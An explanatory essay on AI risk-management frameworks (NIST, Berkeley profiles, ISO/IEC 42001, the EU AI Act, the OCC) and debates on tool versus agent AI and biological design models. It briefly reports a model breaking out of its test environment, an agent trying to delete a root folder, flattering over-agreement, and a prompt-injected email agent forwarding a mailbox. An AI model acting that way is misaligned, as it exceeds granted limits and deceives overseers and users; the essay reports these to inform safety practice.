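NIST allows for "profiles", which adapt its framework to a sector or a technology. In July 2024, as directed by an executive order from President Biden, it published one for generative models. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

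| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats and incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
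| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, or unreasonable distrust |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
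| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace |

All four routes to harm appear here. Homogenization covers the risk that many people rely on the same error, and NIST mentions hiring and lending as areas where using the same algorithm could make failures coincide.

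With the list, a company can start Map by asking whether the model does any of these twelve things, rather than what the model is for. A tester can find out whether an image generator will produce a sexual picture of a named woman without knowing who might request one or why. The approach works less well for confabulation, because a tester can count false statements but can't judge how much they matter without knowing whether the reader wants a bedtime story or instructions for dosing insulin.

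The profile also suggests actions for parts of the original framework. Under the Map function, the company should document foreseeable misuse and off-label use, and identify illegal uses that would exceed its risk tolerance. It should reassess the risks when it adapts a model to a new field. NIST also suggests warning systems that detect when people start using a model in a field where the earlier assumptions may not hold.

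The warning system comes closest to making up for the missing intended use. If the share of conversations about medicine doses rises from 0.5% to 4% in a month, the company can treat dosage advice as a use in its own right, with its own tests and error limit. But it would in effect be mapping each use only after people had started to rely on the answers. It would also need to analyse private conversations, at least automatically. The method does not help with open-weight models, because the developer sees none of the conversations.

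A list of known harms also goes out of date. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence. It cited research finding that language models of the time gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offered, and it recommended that assessments continue. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models gave more than minimal help, so the finding could be relied on for only about a year. NIST acknowledged that some risks of generative AI are unknown, and that others are hard to estimate because the users, inputs and outputs vary so much.

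### Berkeley's profile for developers

NIST wrote its profile for everyone from developers to office users. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one mainly for the companies that build the largest models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, kept NIST's four functions and singled out nine steps as the minimum for any developer that uses the profile:

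1. Review the other eight steps before each major decision to invest in, develop or release a model.
2. Take responsibility for the risks that the developer is better placed than others to assess or reduce.
3. Set thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable.
4. Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their effects on people.
5. Work out whether the model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm, for instance through failures that occur in many places at once.
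6. Have teams attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming.
7. Keep track of important risks even when there is no way yet to measure them.
8. Reduce risk throughout the model's life, for example by independent audits or by releasing it in stages.
9. Report the risks to customers, regulators and others who need to know.

The fourth step replaces intended use with foreseeable use, which suits a chat model much better. A developer may intend its model for homework and office work, but can easily foresee that lonely or desperate people will confide in the model. The Berkeley profile requires the developer to consider these people, whom it could ignore under a strict reading of intended use.

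But foreseeing a use is not enough to manage its risks. OpenAI could have foreseen that troubled people would talk to GPT-4o, but its tests reportedly missed the model's excessive agreement. This was a failure of Measure more than of Map. A longer list of uses would not have helped unless someone had also devised a test for this fault and acted on the result.

The second step deals with how knowledge is divided between developer and customer, which leaves each better placed to manage different parts of a risk. If a model invents court cases, the developer can measure how often this happens and retrain the model, while a law firm can require its lawyers to look up every case before filing. Some risks fall almost entirely to the developer. If 300 hospitals use the same model, no single hospital can see that they would all make the same mistake on the same day, but the developer can because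 it knows which hospitals use the model.

Barrett and colleagues don't present their profile as a substitute for industry-specific rules, and they note that it does not contain all the guidance an application in a given sector may need. The second view is therefore more compatible with the first than the argument between them suggests. A developer could follow the Berkeley profile for the model, and a bank could then apply its own model risk management to the one task it has chosen. The two views still conflict over public chatbots, where no institution like the bank has chosen a single task and manages its risks.

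The profile's main weakness is that the developer sets the thresholds in the third step, even though it has a financial incentive to release the model. Banks use effective challenge to counter this sort of incentive. Independent audits could do the same for a developer, provided the auditors have enough access and the developer can't replace them because it dislikes their findings.

### What an ISO certificate shows

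In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two standards on managing AI. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, applies the ISO 31000 cycle to AI. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. An organisation that already follows ISO 31000 keeps the same steps and gets advice on sources of risk particular to AI, such as unsuitable training data, and on how risk changes over a system's life.

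An organisation can obtain a certificate for meeting the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, which concern its management system, meaning the policies, people and procedures through which it runs its AI work. The organisation must decide which activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, and assign responsibilities. It must assess and treat its AI risks, and assess what its AI systems could do to individuals and society. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct whatever is not working.

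A certificate is useful to a customer because it shows that an outside auditor examined these arrangements and found that they met the standard. A company with a certificate should be able to name the person in charge of a model, produce the model's risk assessment, and explain what happens after a complaint, which many companies without one could not do.

But the certificate is about the organisation and doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. The health chatbot described earlier caused ten harmful events a day when the company's limit was five. If the company recorded the excess, had the right manager approve a higher limit, and scheduled a review, it might satisfy the auditor even if the chatbot kept causing harm at the same rate. If the company replaced the model a month after the audit, the certificate would normally stay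 valid, because under the standard, the management system is meant to deal with such changes.

A buyer should check which products and offices a company's certificate covers, since the company may have certified its customer-service tools but not the model it is selling. The buyer should also ask for test results on the task it plans to use the model for. For a general-purpose model, these results are more valuable than the certificate, which can't replace them.

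### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains both approaches. Its rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what a system is for. A system intended to assess people's creditworthiness, for example, is high-risk, so its provider has to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that provides the model, whatever customers do with it. A business that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as scoring borrowers, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

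For general-purpose models, independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. The provider first writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit such risks. For each model, it then goes through these steps:

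1. Identification. The provider always considers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for others that the model's abilities might create.
2. Analysis. It gathers general information about each risk, tests the model, works out scenarios in which harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
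3. Acceptance. It compares the results with criteria it set beforehand, leaving a safety margin for errors in the estimates.
4. Treatment. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or it delays, restricts or withdraws the model.
5. Reporting. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, keeps watching after release, and reports serious incidents.

These steps follow the ISO cycle fairly closely. The main change is that they start from scenarios of harm instead of an intended use. An analyst can ask how a novice might use a chat model to make a pathogen, step by step, and test the model on the steps that novices find hardest, without needing a full list of the model's other uses.

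The chapter's drawback is its narrow scope. It concentrates on large-scale harm, so it mostly doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a parent bad advice about a child's fever. If the chatbot is not a high-risk system either, the parent depends on general consumer and product law.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for most uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028. These dates may have changed, so it is worth companies checking the text in force before planning around them. The proposed postponement did not cover the main duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025.

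### Whether the frameworks lower risk

Critics object that these documents mostly describe procedures, and that a company could follow every one of them and still release a harmful model. This objection has considerable merit. NIST calls its framework "outcome-focused", but most of the outcomes are facts about the organisation, such as having documented who is responsible for what. A few go further, including one that requires the company to demonstrate that a system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. But NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so the company can meet this requirement by setting a high one.

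The framework also lists nine benefits that users can expect. These include better processes, a stronger culture and clearer accountability, but not fewer people harmed.

In 2023, NIST planned to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy AI systems are, and encouraged organisations to check whether the framework had helped them. It also argued that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is high or low. That is correct, but the framework's benefits are also unmeasured, so they too could be large or small.

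In a different defence, Barrett and colleagues argue that if all developers adopt the same good practices, a careful company no longer loses business to a careless one, and customers and regulators can judge developers against those practices. The group also published a retrospective test that applied draft guidance to models companies had already released. Such a test can show whether developers could follow the guidance and what it would have flagged, but not how many people it would have spared from harm, because nobody can repeat the release with the guidance in place.

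Bank guidance is also largely procedural, but a bank can check whether its procedures work by looking at its losses. The equivalent data for general-purpose models is poor. NIST noted in 2024 that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, and that public databases decided case by case what to include, some of them based on press coverage. Incident counts can also easily mislead, because a company that adopts a framework and starts looking properly for problems may go from 20 known incidents a year to 60 while causing less harm. Careful companies are also likely to adopt frameworks first, so they would probably have better records even if the frameworks had no effect.

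A company could get better evidence from its own products. Suppose it has 20 teams building on the same chat model. It picks ten at random to adopt the framework in January, and the rest adopt it in July. In June, graders who don't know which team is which assess 3,000 answers from each. If about 120 answers (0.4%) are seriously wrong in the first group and 240 (0.8%) in the second, the framework has probably helped, unless one or two bad teams account for the difference. The trial would test the claim that better procedures lead to fewer ordinary errors, but it would not measure the framework's effect on rare catastrophes.

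On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework and asked for public comment. The draft is called the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is also the current title of NIST's topic page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). The new name does not necessarily mean a narrower subject, because the announcement describes the draft as the successor to version 1.0. The accompanying diagram still names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the draft appears to keep these four functions.

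## The view that lack of agency lowers the risk, and whether the lack lasts

Supporters of the third view argue mainly that if a model only answers, most harms require a person to read the answer, believe it and act on it, and that person can stop at any point. They also expect some dangers to largely disappear, because a program without goals has no reason to deceive its testers or resist a shutdown. They claim only that the risk is lower, since even a model that never acts can be involved in serious harm. Their argument also assumes that the model will continue to lack agency, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption.

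### Tool AI and AI services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI with goals of its own. He thought the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which was far better than he was at planning routes but had no "utility" that it was trying to maximise. It shows a route, which the driver can take or ignore.

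*Tools versus agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent carries out the best action. The post gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent might start on the first, but a tool's user would see both and could choose the second.

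That choice is easy because anyone can see what is wrong with the first plan. But a 400-step plan for reorganising a hospital's drug purchasing might have its fault at step 212, and the summary helps only if it mentions the effects the user would object to. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, classed tool AI as a kind of planning "Oracle", a system that works out plans for others to carry out. The classification is fair because the search for a plan is the same in both of Karnofsky's definitions. The extra safety comes from the person who reads the summary, so it is limited by that person's understanding.

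In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied a similar idea to an economy of AI programs. He argued that companies develop AI to provide services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Each service works within a limited time and budget and stops when it delivers the result. Together, such services could eventually do any task people want done, including developing new services. This would give people extremely capable AI without building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

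Drexler argues that people can get most of the benefits of such agents without building them. He doesn't say that nobody will build them, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes concerns about agents are important. His argument leaves open whether people will be content with the benefits they can get without agents.

### How Scientist AI would work

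The most detailed design comes from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited means to affect the world. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

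The system has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. A separate inference machine takes a question and returns a probability, which it calculates by averaging over the theories. For example, a hospital could ask whether a planned change to its dosing software will seriously harm a patient this year.

1. The world model proposes two theories. Under theory A the change is nearly harmless, with a 1% chance of serious harm. Under theory B it leads to overdoses in patients with weak kidneys, and the chance is 60%. Before looking at the hospital's records, the model considers the theories equally probable.
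2. The records are nine times as likely under theory A as under theory B. By Bayes' rule, A now has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1.
3. The inference machine averages the two: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069, or about 7%.

A system that relied only on its best theory would have answered 1%. Most of the 7% comes from the theory that is probably wrong, and a hospital with a limit of 5% would investigate before going ahead. An earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), derives more cautious bounds on the risk by searching for the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. Here that could mean using the 60% figure, which would protect patients if theory B were true but would also block many harmless changes.

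A Scientist AI is supposed to lack goals because of how it is trained. Unlike a chatbot, it would not learn to earn good ratings from people. It would treat a statement as something somebody said, which may or may not be true. If a web page claims that a pill cures cancer, the world model has to explain why the page exists, and one good theory is that its owner sells the pill. The training would reward accurate probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone would like to be true.

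Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the Scientist AI for research, and they also propose it as a guardrail for agents. The agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Somebody still has to define harm and set the limit, as in the ISO cycle.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't describe a trained Scientist AI that anyone could test. There are far too many possible theories to list, so neural networks would have to estimate the averages over them. The main technical doubt is about these estimates, because their accuracy is hard to check when a question is unlike anything in the data. A simpler problem is that someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would most probably achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. The model would still have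 no goals, but the person and the model together would be an agent, and a short program could replace the person.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

US bank supervision now applies the same idea. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework that its examiners may use to review a bank's AI. It is mainly for generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out, so it covers the letter-drafting program that had no guidance of its own in April.

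Under the framework, the risk class of a use may depend on its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much of the deciding and acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. The OCC contrasts these factors with technical sophistication, giving the example that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with internal drafting.

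A simple rule can carry more risk than a complex model. A rule that refunds any disputed fee under $50 takes one line of code, but once customers discover it, they can dispute every such fee. A language model that drafts internal memos is far more complicated, but its mistakes usually reach only the employee who asked for the memo. This reasoning resembles the idea of materiality in SR 26-2.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the factors that may be relevant when a bank classifies a use. They include whether a decision can be reversed, its impact on customers and on the bank's finances, how sensitive the data is, what permissions the system has, and which other systems depend on it. The framework offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that as the potential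 consequences rise, a bank may need tighter restrictions on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures. A bank puts each use in a tier, so the same model can be in a low tier for drafting and a high one for payments.

Examiners also distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each output before the bank uses it, and a human on the loop, who watches the system as it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If a program makes 20 payments a minute and the person watching needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the program will have made 200 payments by then. That may be acceptable if the bank can easily get the money back, but not if the payments went to accounts abroad.

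Morrison Foerster points out that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable requirements, and most of its suggestions are phrased with "may" or "could". The OCC also expects to keep updating it. The framework shows how one supervisor thinks about agency, but there is no evidence yet on whether banks that follow it lose less money or harm fewer customers.

Banks may assume that a model belongs in a low risk tier because it only drafts text. Suppose a model drafts letters telling 5,000 bank customers how long they have to appeal a decision, and it gives the wrong deadline. The model has no agency and an employee approved every letter, but some customers will lose their appeals. The OCC's criteria allow for this because they include consequences as well as agency, but the person classifying the model has to think of those consequences.

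### Why Berkeley wrote a separate profile for agents

In February 2026, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a second profile, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and others. Newman had also worked on the profile for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication that summarised the new profile, the group considered existing frameworks largely applicable to agents but too focused on the model. These frameworks can miss what the model has access to, how it communicates with other agents, and differences in its infrastructure.

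Testing the model alone won't reveal, for example, that somebody has given it permission to delete customer records. Capabilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. A program that can only read email or only send it can't leak much, but if it can do both, a stranger's message may be able to trick it into forwarding the rest of the mailbox.

The profile follows NIST's four functions and adds controls for these problems. An organisation should give an agent only the access it needs for its task, a principle called least privilege. The organisation should also log what the agent does, require human approval for high-risk actions, and be able to shut down all or part of the system. The profile grades autonomy from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Systems at L4 and L5 need extra measures, such as an emergency shutdown.

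This gives the third view some support. If agents need all these controls in addition to the usual ones, a system without agency avoids considerable risk, or at least considerable work. The group also found that managing the risks of agents takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI. But the profile adds to existing guidance, and it doesn't suggest that organisations can take less care with models at L0.

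Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined eleven definitions of agentic AI from regulators and other bodies and argue that it is a mistake to treat autonomy as a matter of level. In their view, the change that matters is structural, from a model that runs once to a model in a loop that can act, see the result and act again. They warn that reserving the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 would give a regulatory safe harbour to level 3 systems that already plan and carry out several steps.

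The warning is useful, but organisations still need a scale, because a loop that can only search a library catalogue has the same structure as one that can empty a bank account. An organisation could reassess a system when a loop appears in it, then use the scale to decide how much work to put into the reassessment.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The best-known case that the lack of agency won't last is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. The "want" is a figure of speech for two pressures on the people who build and use AI.

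Companies face economic pressure to let software act on its own, because a tool has to wait for a person. If a company's software can act as soon as it has an answer, the company will be faster and cheaper than a competitor whose employees approve every step. The competitor must then remove the approvals or lose business.

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking. A system that learns to choose actions can use the same skill to choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a problem, and when to look something up in a database. A pure tool can't do any of this, so it will give worse answers even to someone who only wants answers.

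The economic argument has held up well. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that by August 2026 organisations were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the website of a book on the dangers of advanced AI, says developers are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it.

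The evidence for the other argument is mixed. Language models got most of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read next, which is about as tool-like as training can be. Anyone who took Branwen's argument to mean that tools would stay stupid was wrong. But Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to a later stage of training, in which models try to solve problems and developers reward solutions that a computer can verify. So developers have generally started with a tool and then trained it to act.

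The pressure varies by field. Reid and colleagues note that agents do best in programming, where errors show up quickly and software can check the result. They struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. A law firm that removes its lawyers from the process loses its only reliable check, so it has a commercial reason to keep them.

*Tools want to become agents*, another LessWrong post, describes a less obvious route to agency. Suppose a manager asks a planning tool for the most effective way to clear a backlog of complaints with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and may be the best one. A good planner could therefore recommend giving the AI access to the mailbox and letting it handle the complaints. It could reach that conclusion without any desire for power, and the recommendation may be sound. The manager can refuse, but would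 be turning down the most efficient plan.

*If Anyone Builds It* takes the stronger position that engineers can't keep models docile just by wishing to, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is evidence that a model may take unexpected initiative once it has tools, but it is much weaker evidence about a model without them, because o1 could not have left the environment without a way to run commands.

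### How easily a model gains tools

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model with two layers of software around it, a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, and sometimes a memory. Neither layer requires changing the model, and anyone can download an open-source harness.

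Osmond and Jego conclude that agency has little to do with how advanced a model is. In their account, a state-of-the-art language model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can write to a database is highly agentic. This fits the OCC's example, but it is an oversimplification. Reid and colleagues say that a harness and scaffold are necessary but not enough to make a competent agent, because the model must also be good at planning and using tools. A 2020 language model put in a loop will probably repeat itself without making progress, whereas a model trained by its developer to use tools may start doing useful work or causing damage within minutes.

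Even if a developer plans to sell a model only as a chatbot, it can connect the model to a common harness in a sealed test environment before release and see what the model can do. The developer can then judge how much of the safety comes from the model itself and how much comes from the lack of a connection that any customer could add.

Customers can turn a model into an agent even when the developer offers only text output. A program on the customer's computer can run code that the model writes and send the result back as the next prompt. The developer might notice an odd pattern of requests and could then close the account.

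The developer has no such option once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that define the trained network. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes an open-weight language model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. They argue that this company has fundamentally changed the system's agency, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't make clear who is liable for the consequences. The developer's own assessment may have been accurate for a model that only produces text. Since the developer can't recall the copies, it would be safer to assume from the start that somebody will connect the model to whatever tools and data it can use.

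### Limits on permissions

A bank or hospital is in a much better position, because it controls what its own systems can reach. Defenders of the third view can reply to Branwen that an organisation can enforce the lack of agency instead of relying on it to last by itself. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports similar advice from a lawyer, Alexander Boyd, who says banks should begin by writing down what each AI tool may do, which customer data it can reach and who can shut it down, particularly where an agent can change account records or carry out transactions.

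Reducing an agent's agency is one of the main ways experienced developers try to lower its risk. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had dealt with risks in agentic products. Many of the controls these developers described, such as human approval, limits on actions and restricted access, made the product less agentic. The researchers see a tension here, because companies add agency to make a product more useful and then remove some of it to make the product safe. All the developers worked for one company, and they lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked.

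The strength of a limit depends on how the developer sets it. Many of the agents had written instructions about what they should not do, but eight of the 35 developers raised the concern that an agent might break them. One said that "the constraints are not really constraints." Another developer's agent drew the attention of the company's cybersecurity team by "trying to find and delete root folder". An instruction not to delete files makes such an attempt less likely, while an account without permission to delete files makes the attempt fail. Osmond and Jego treat an agent as strictly bound by both its instructions and its tools, but the interviews suggest that only the limits on tools are strict.

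The best argument for the third view is that a drafting model with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment, however capable it is and however cleverly someone manipulates it. Nobody has to predict the model's behaviour to know this, but most measures that make an agent safer can be trusted only if someone can predict how it will behave. The guarantee covers only the model's own actions, so a manipulated model can still draft a letter that persuades an employee to pay.

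### One model in three jobs

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 complaints about fees each month and uses a language model to help with them. Over two years, the bank gives the model more to do without changing the model itself.

At first the model drafts replies to complaints. It can read the complaint but has no access to the customer's account. An employee decides whether the customer should get a refund, tells the model, checks the draft and sends it. The bank assesses whether the replies are accurate and clear.

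Next, the bank asks the model to recommend whether to refund the fee, though an employee still approves each payment. The old assessment is now nearly useless, because a model that writes excellent letters may be poor at applying the bank's fee policy. The model also needs to read account histories, so the bank has to review privacy again. But testing is easier than for letters, because the bank can run the model on several thousand old complaints and compare its recommendations with the decisions of experienced staff. The bank should also check whether the errors fall mainly on particular customers, such as those who write poor English.

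Say the test shows that the model recommends a refund that isn't due in 3% of cases and refuses one that is due in 1%. That makes 300 wrong refunds and 100 wrong refusals a month. If employees catch 70% of both, 90 wrong refunds and 30 wrong refusals get through. At $40 each, the wrong refunds cost $3,600.

At two minutes each, 10,000 approvals take about 333 hours a month, which costs $10,000 at $30 an hour. Without them, all 300 wrong refunds would go through and cost $12,000, which is $8,400 more than with the approvals. The bank would appear to save $1,600 a month by letting the software pay whatever the model recommends, a small example of the economic pressure Branwen describes.

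The calculation is wrong because it assumes that customers will keep sending the same complaints. Once payment is automatic, people can try different wordings until one works, and then share it. If this brings in 500 extra false claims a month and the model accepts half of them, the bank loses another 250 × $40 = $10,000, and the saving of $1,600 becomes a loss of $8,400. The model is no less accurate on honest complaints than it was in the test. Wrong refusals also rise from 30 to 100 a month, and these customers' losses don't appear in the bank's calculation.

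Employees also caught mistakes that nobody had thought to list. Suppose an error in the payment software turns cents into dollars, so that a $40 refund becomes $4,000. Any employee would have stopped a $4,000 refund of a bank fee. If no employee checks the refunds, and there are about 170 a day, the bank would pay out roughly $680,000 a day until someone noticed. A limit of $100 per refund, set in a separate system that neither the model nor the payment software can change, would stop all of these payments.

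The table shows what the bank has to reassess at each stage. The tiers only illustrate how a bank might classify the three uses.

| | Drafts letters | Recommends refunds | Pays refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output | An employee edits and sends it | An employee approves the payment | Software pays at once |
| Access | Complaint text | Account history, read only | Account history, and permission to pay |
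| New tests | Accuracy and clarity of letters | Agreement with past decisions, errors by customer group, how many errors employees catch | Resistance to false claims, behaviour when connected software fails |
| New controls | Review before sending | Approval of each refund | Limits per refund and per day, a log, a shutdown procedure, a way for customers to appeal |
| Possible tier | Low | Medium | High |

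In the last stage, the model still only receives a complaint and returns a decision, as it did when an employee was checking. But its impact is now more direct, and directness of impact is one of the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues identified. A bank that asked only whether the model plans or uses a loop would miss this change, which is the most important in the system's history.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that banks may assess a use before deployment and again when there is a material change. A new permission to pay refunds is obviously material, but other changes are easier to miss. Suppose the bank keeps the approvals but cuts the time for each from two minutes to 20 seconds, and employees then catch only 20% of the errors. Each month, 240 wrong refunds would go through, close to the 300 that would go through without approvals, even though the model,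 the software and the official procedure are unchanged. The bank can detect the problem by slipping some recommendations it knows are wrong into the queue each month and counting how many of them employees reject.

The bank also has to make sure that somebody asks for a reassessment. An engineer who connects a model to the payment system may see this as a small improvement rather than a change of use. The bank can have the payment system reject instructions from any program without a current assessment for that use, so that the engineer has to talk to the risk department before the model can pay anyone.

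## The view that capability matters more than agency

Limiting a model's access to tools and systems can stop it from acting, but it doesn't stop a person from acting on what the model produces. Supporters of this view think the second problem is more serious. A model that only answers questions can still give someone a dangerous ability they would not otherwise have, and that person can then take the actions the model can't. Supporters conclude that the strictness of safeguards should depend on how capable the model is.

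### The case for it

Suppose a company has two AI systems. One is an agent that books meeting rooms, orders lunch and moves appointments without asking anyone. The other only answers questions, but it can explain to a biology graduate why an attempt to grow a dangerous virus failed. The booking agent has far more agency, yet nearly everyone would want stricter safeguards on the other system, because the worst the agent can do is waste some money and inconvenience the staff.

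Human approval doesn't help much when the person checking the model's output is planning an attack. A bank employee who checks refunds catches mistakes because she wants the refunds to be right, but an attacker may check the output just as carefully and will use the parts that work.

A bank can add approvals after it finds a problem, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose safeguards before release. At that point, the developer doesn't know who will use the model, though it can at least test what the model can do.

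The main objection is that dangerous abilities are usually also useful ones, so strict safeguards could hold back vaccines as well as weapons. Supporters can reply that the safeguards may be narrow. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 biology test questions and sorted them by risk. They think a chatbot should refuse 249 of them for all ordinary users, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for anyone. These proportions reflect the design of the test, and they consider only a tiny fraction of all biological knowledge dangerous enough to restrict.

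### What biological design models do

A biological design model learns patterns from large collections of protein or DNA sequences, much as a language model learns from text. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, while other models propose sequences that may not exist in nature.

ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, shape and biological function. The user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest. For example, a chemist could specify only the shape of one small region and get back a complete sequence. A laboratory then has to make the protein and test whether it works.

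The protein model ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Candace Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). (A different Chan identified the four characteristics of agency.) Researchers have also used two DNA models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable. Designing a human pathogen would be much harder, because the organism would need several properties at once, such as spreading between people and evading immunity. The review found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

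Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this safeguard doesn't transfer well to protein models, because their input is typically a partial sequence that contains nothing about the user's purpose. Developers therefore have to rely on measures outside the model, such as leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data, checking outputs, and restricting who can use the model. Leaving data out is unreliable, since testers recovered hazardous proteins from ESM3 even though its developer had removed safety-relevant sequences.

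Restricting access works better, but many developers don't do it. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 advanced biological tools. Of those classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. A tool's usefulness for misuse did not correlate with how easily people could get it. Supporters of the fourth view want the most dangerous tools to be the hardest to obtain.

### The argument that EU law should cover ESM3

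*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the EU's AI Act. It concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but argues that it should.

They begin by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing an agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Modest help at several steps can matter. For example, if someone has a 50% chance of success at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Raising the chance to 60% at four steps gives 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or about 1.6%, which is about twice as high. If the other three steps were extremely hard, the overall chance would still double, but perhaps only from one in a million to two in a million.

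The percentages here are invented, and the paper provides no measured ones. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the chain simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice.

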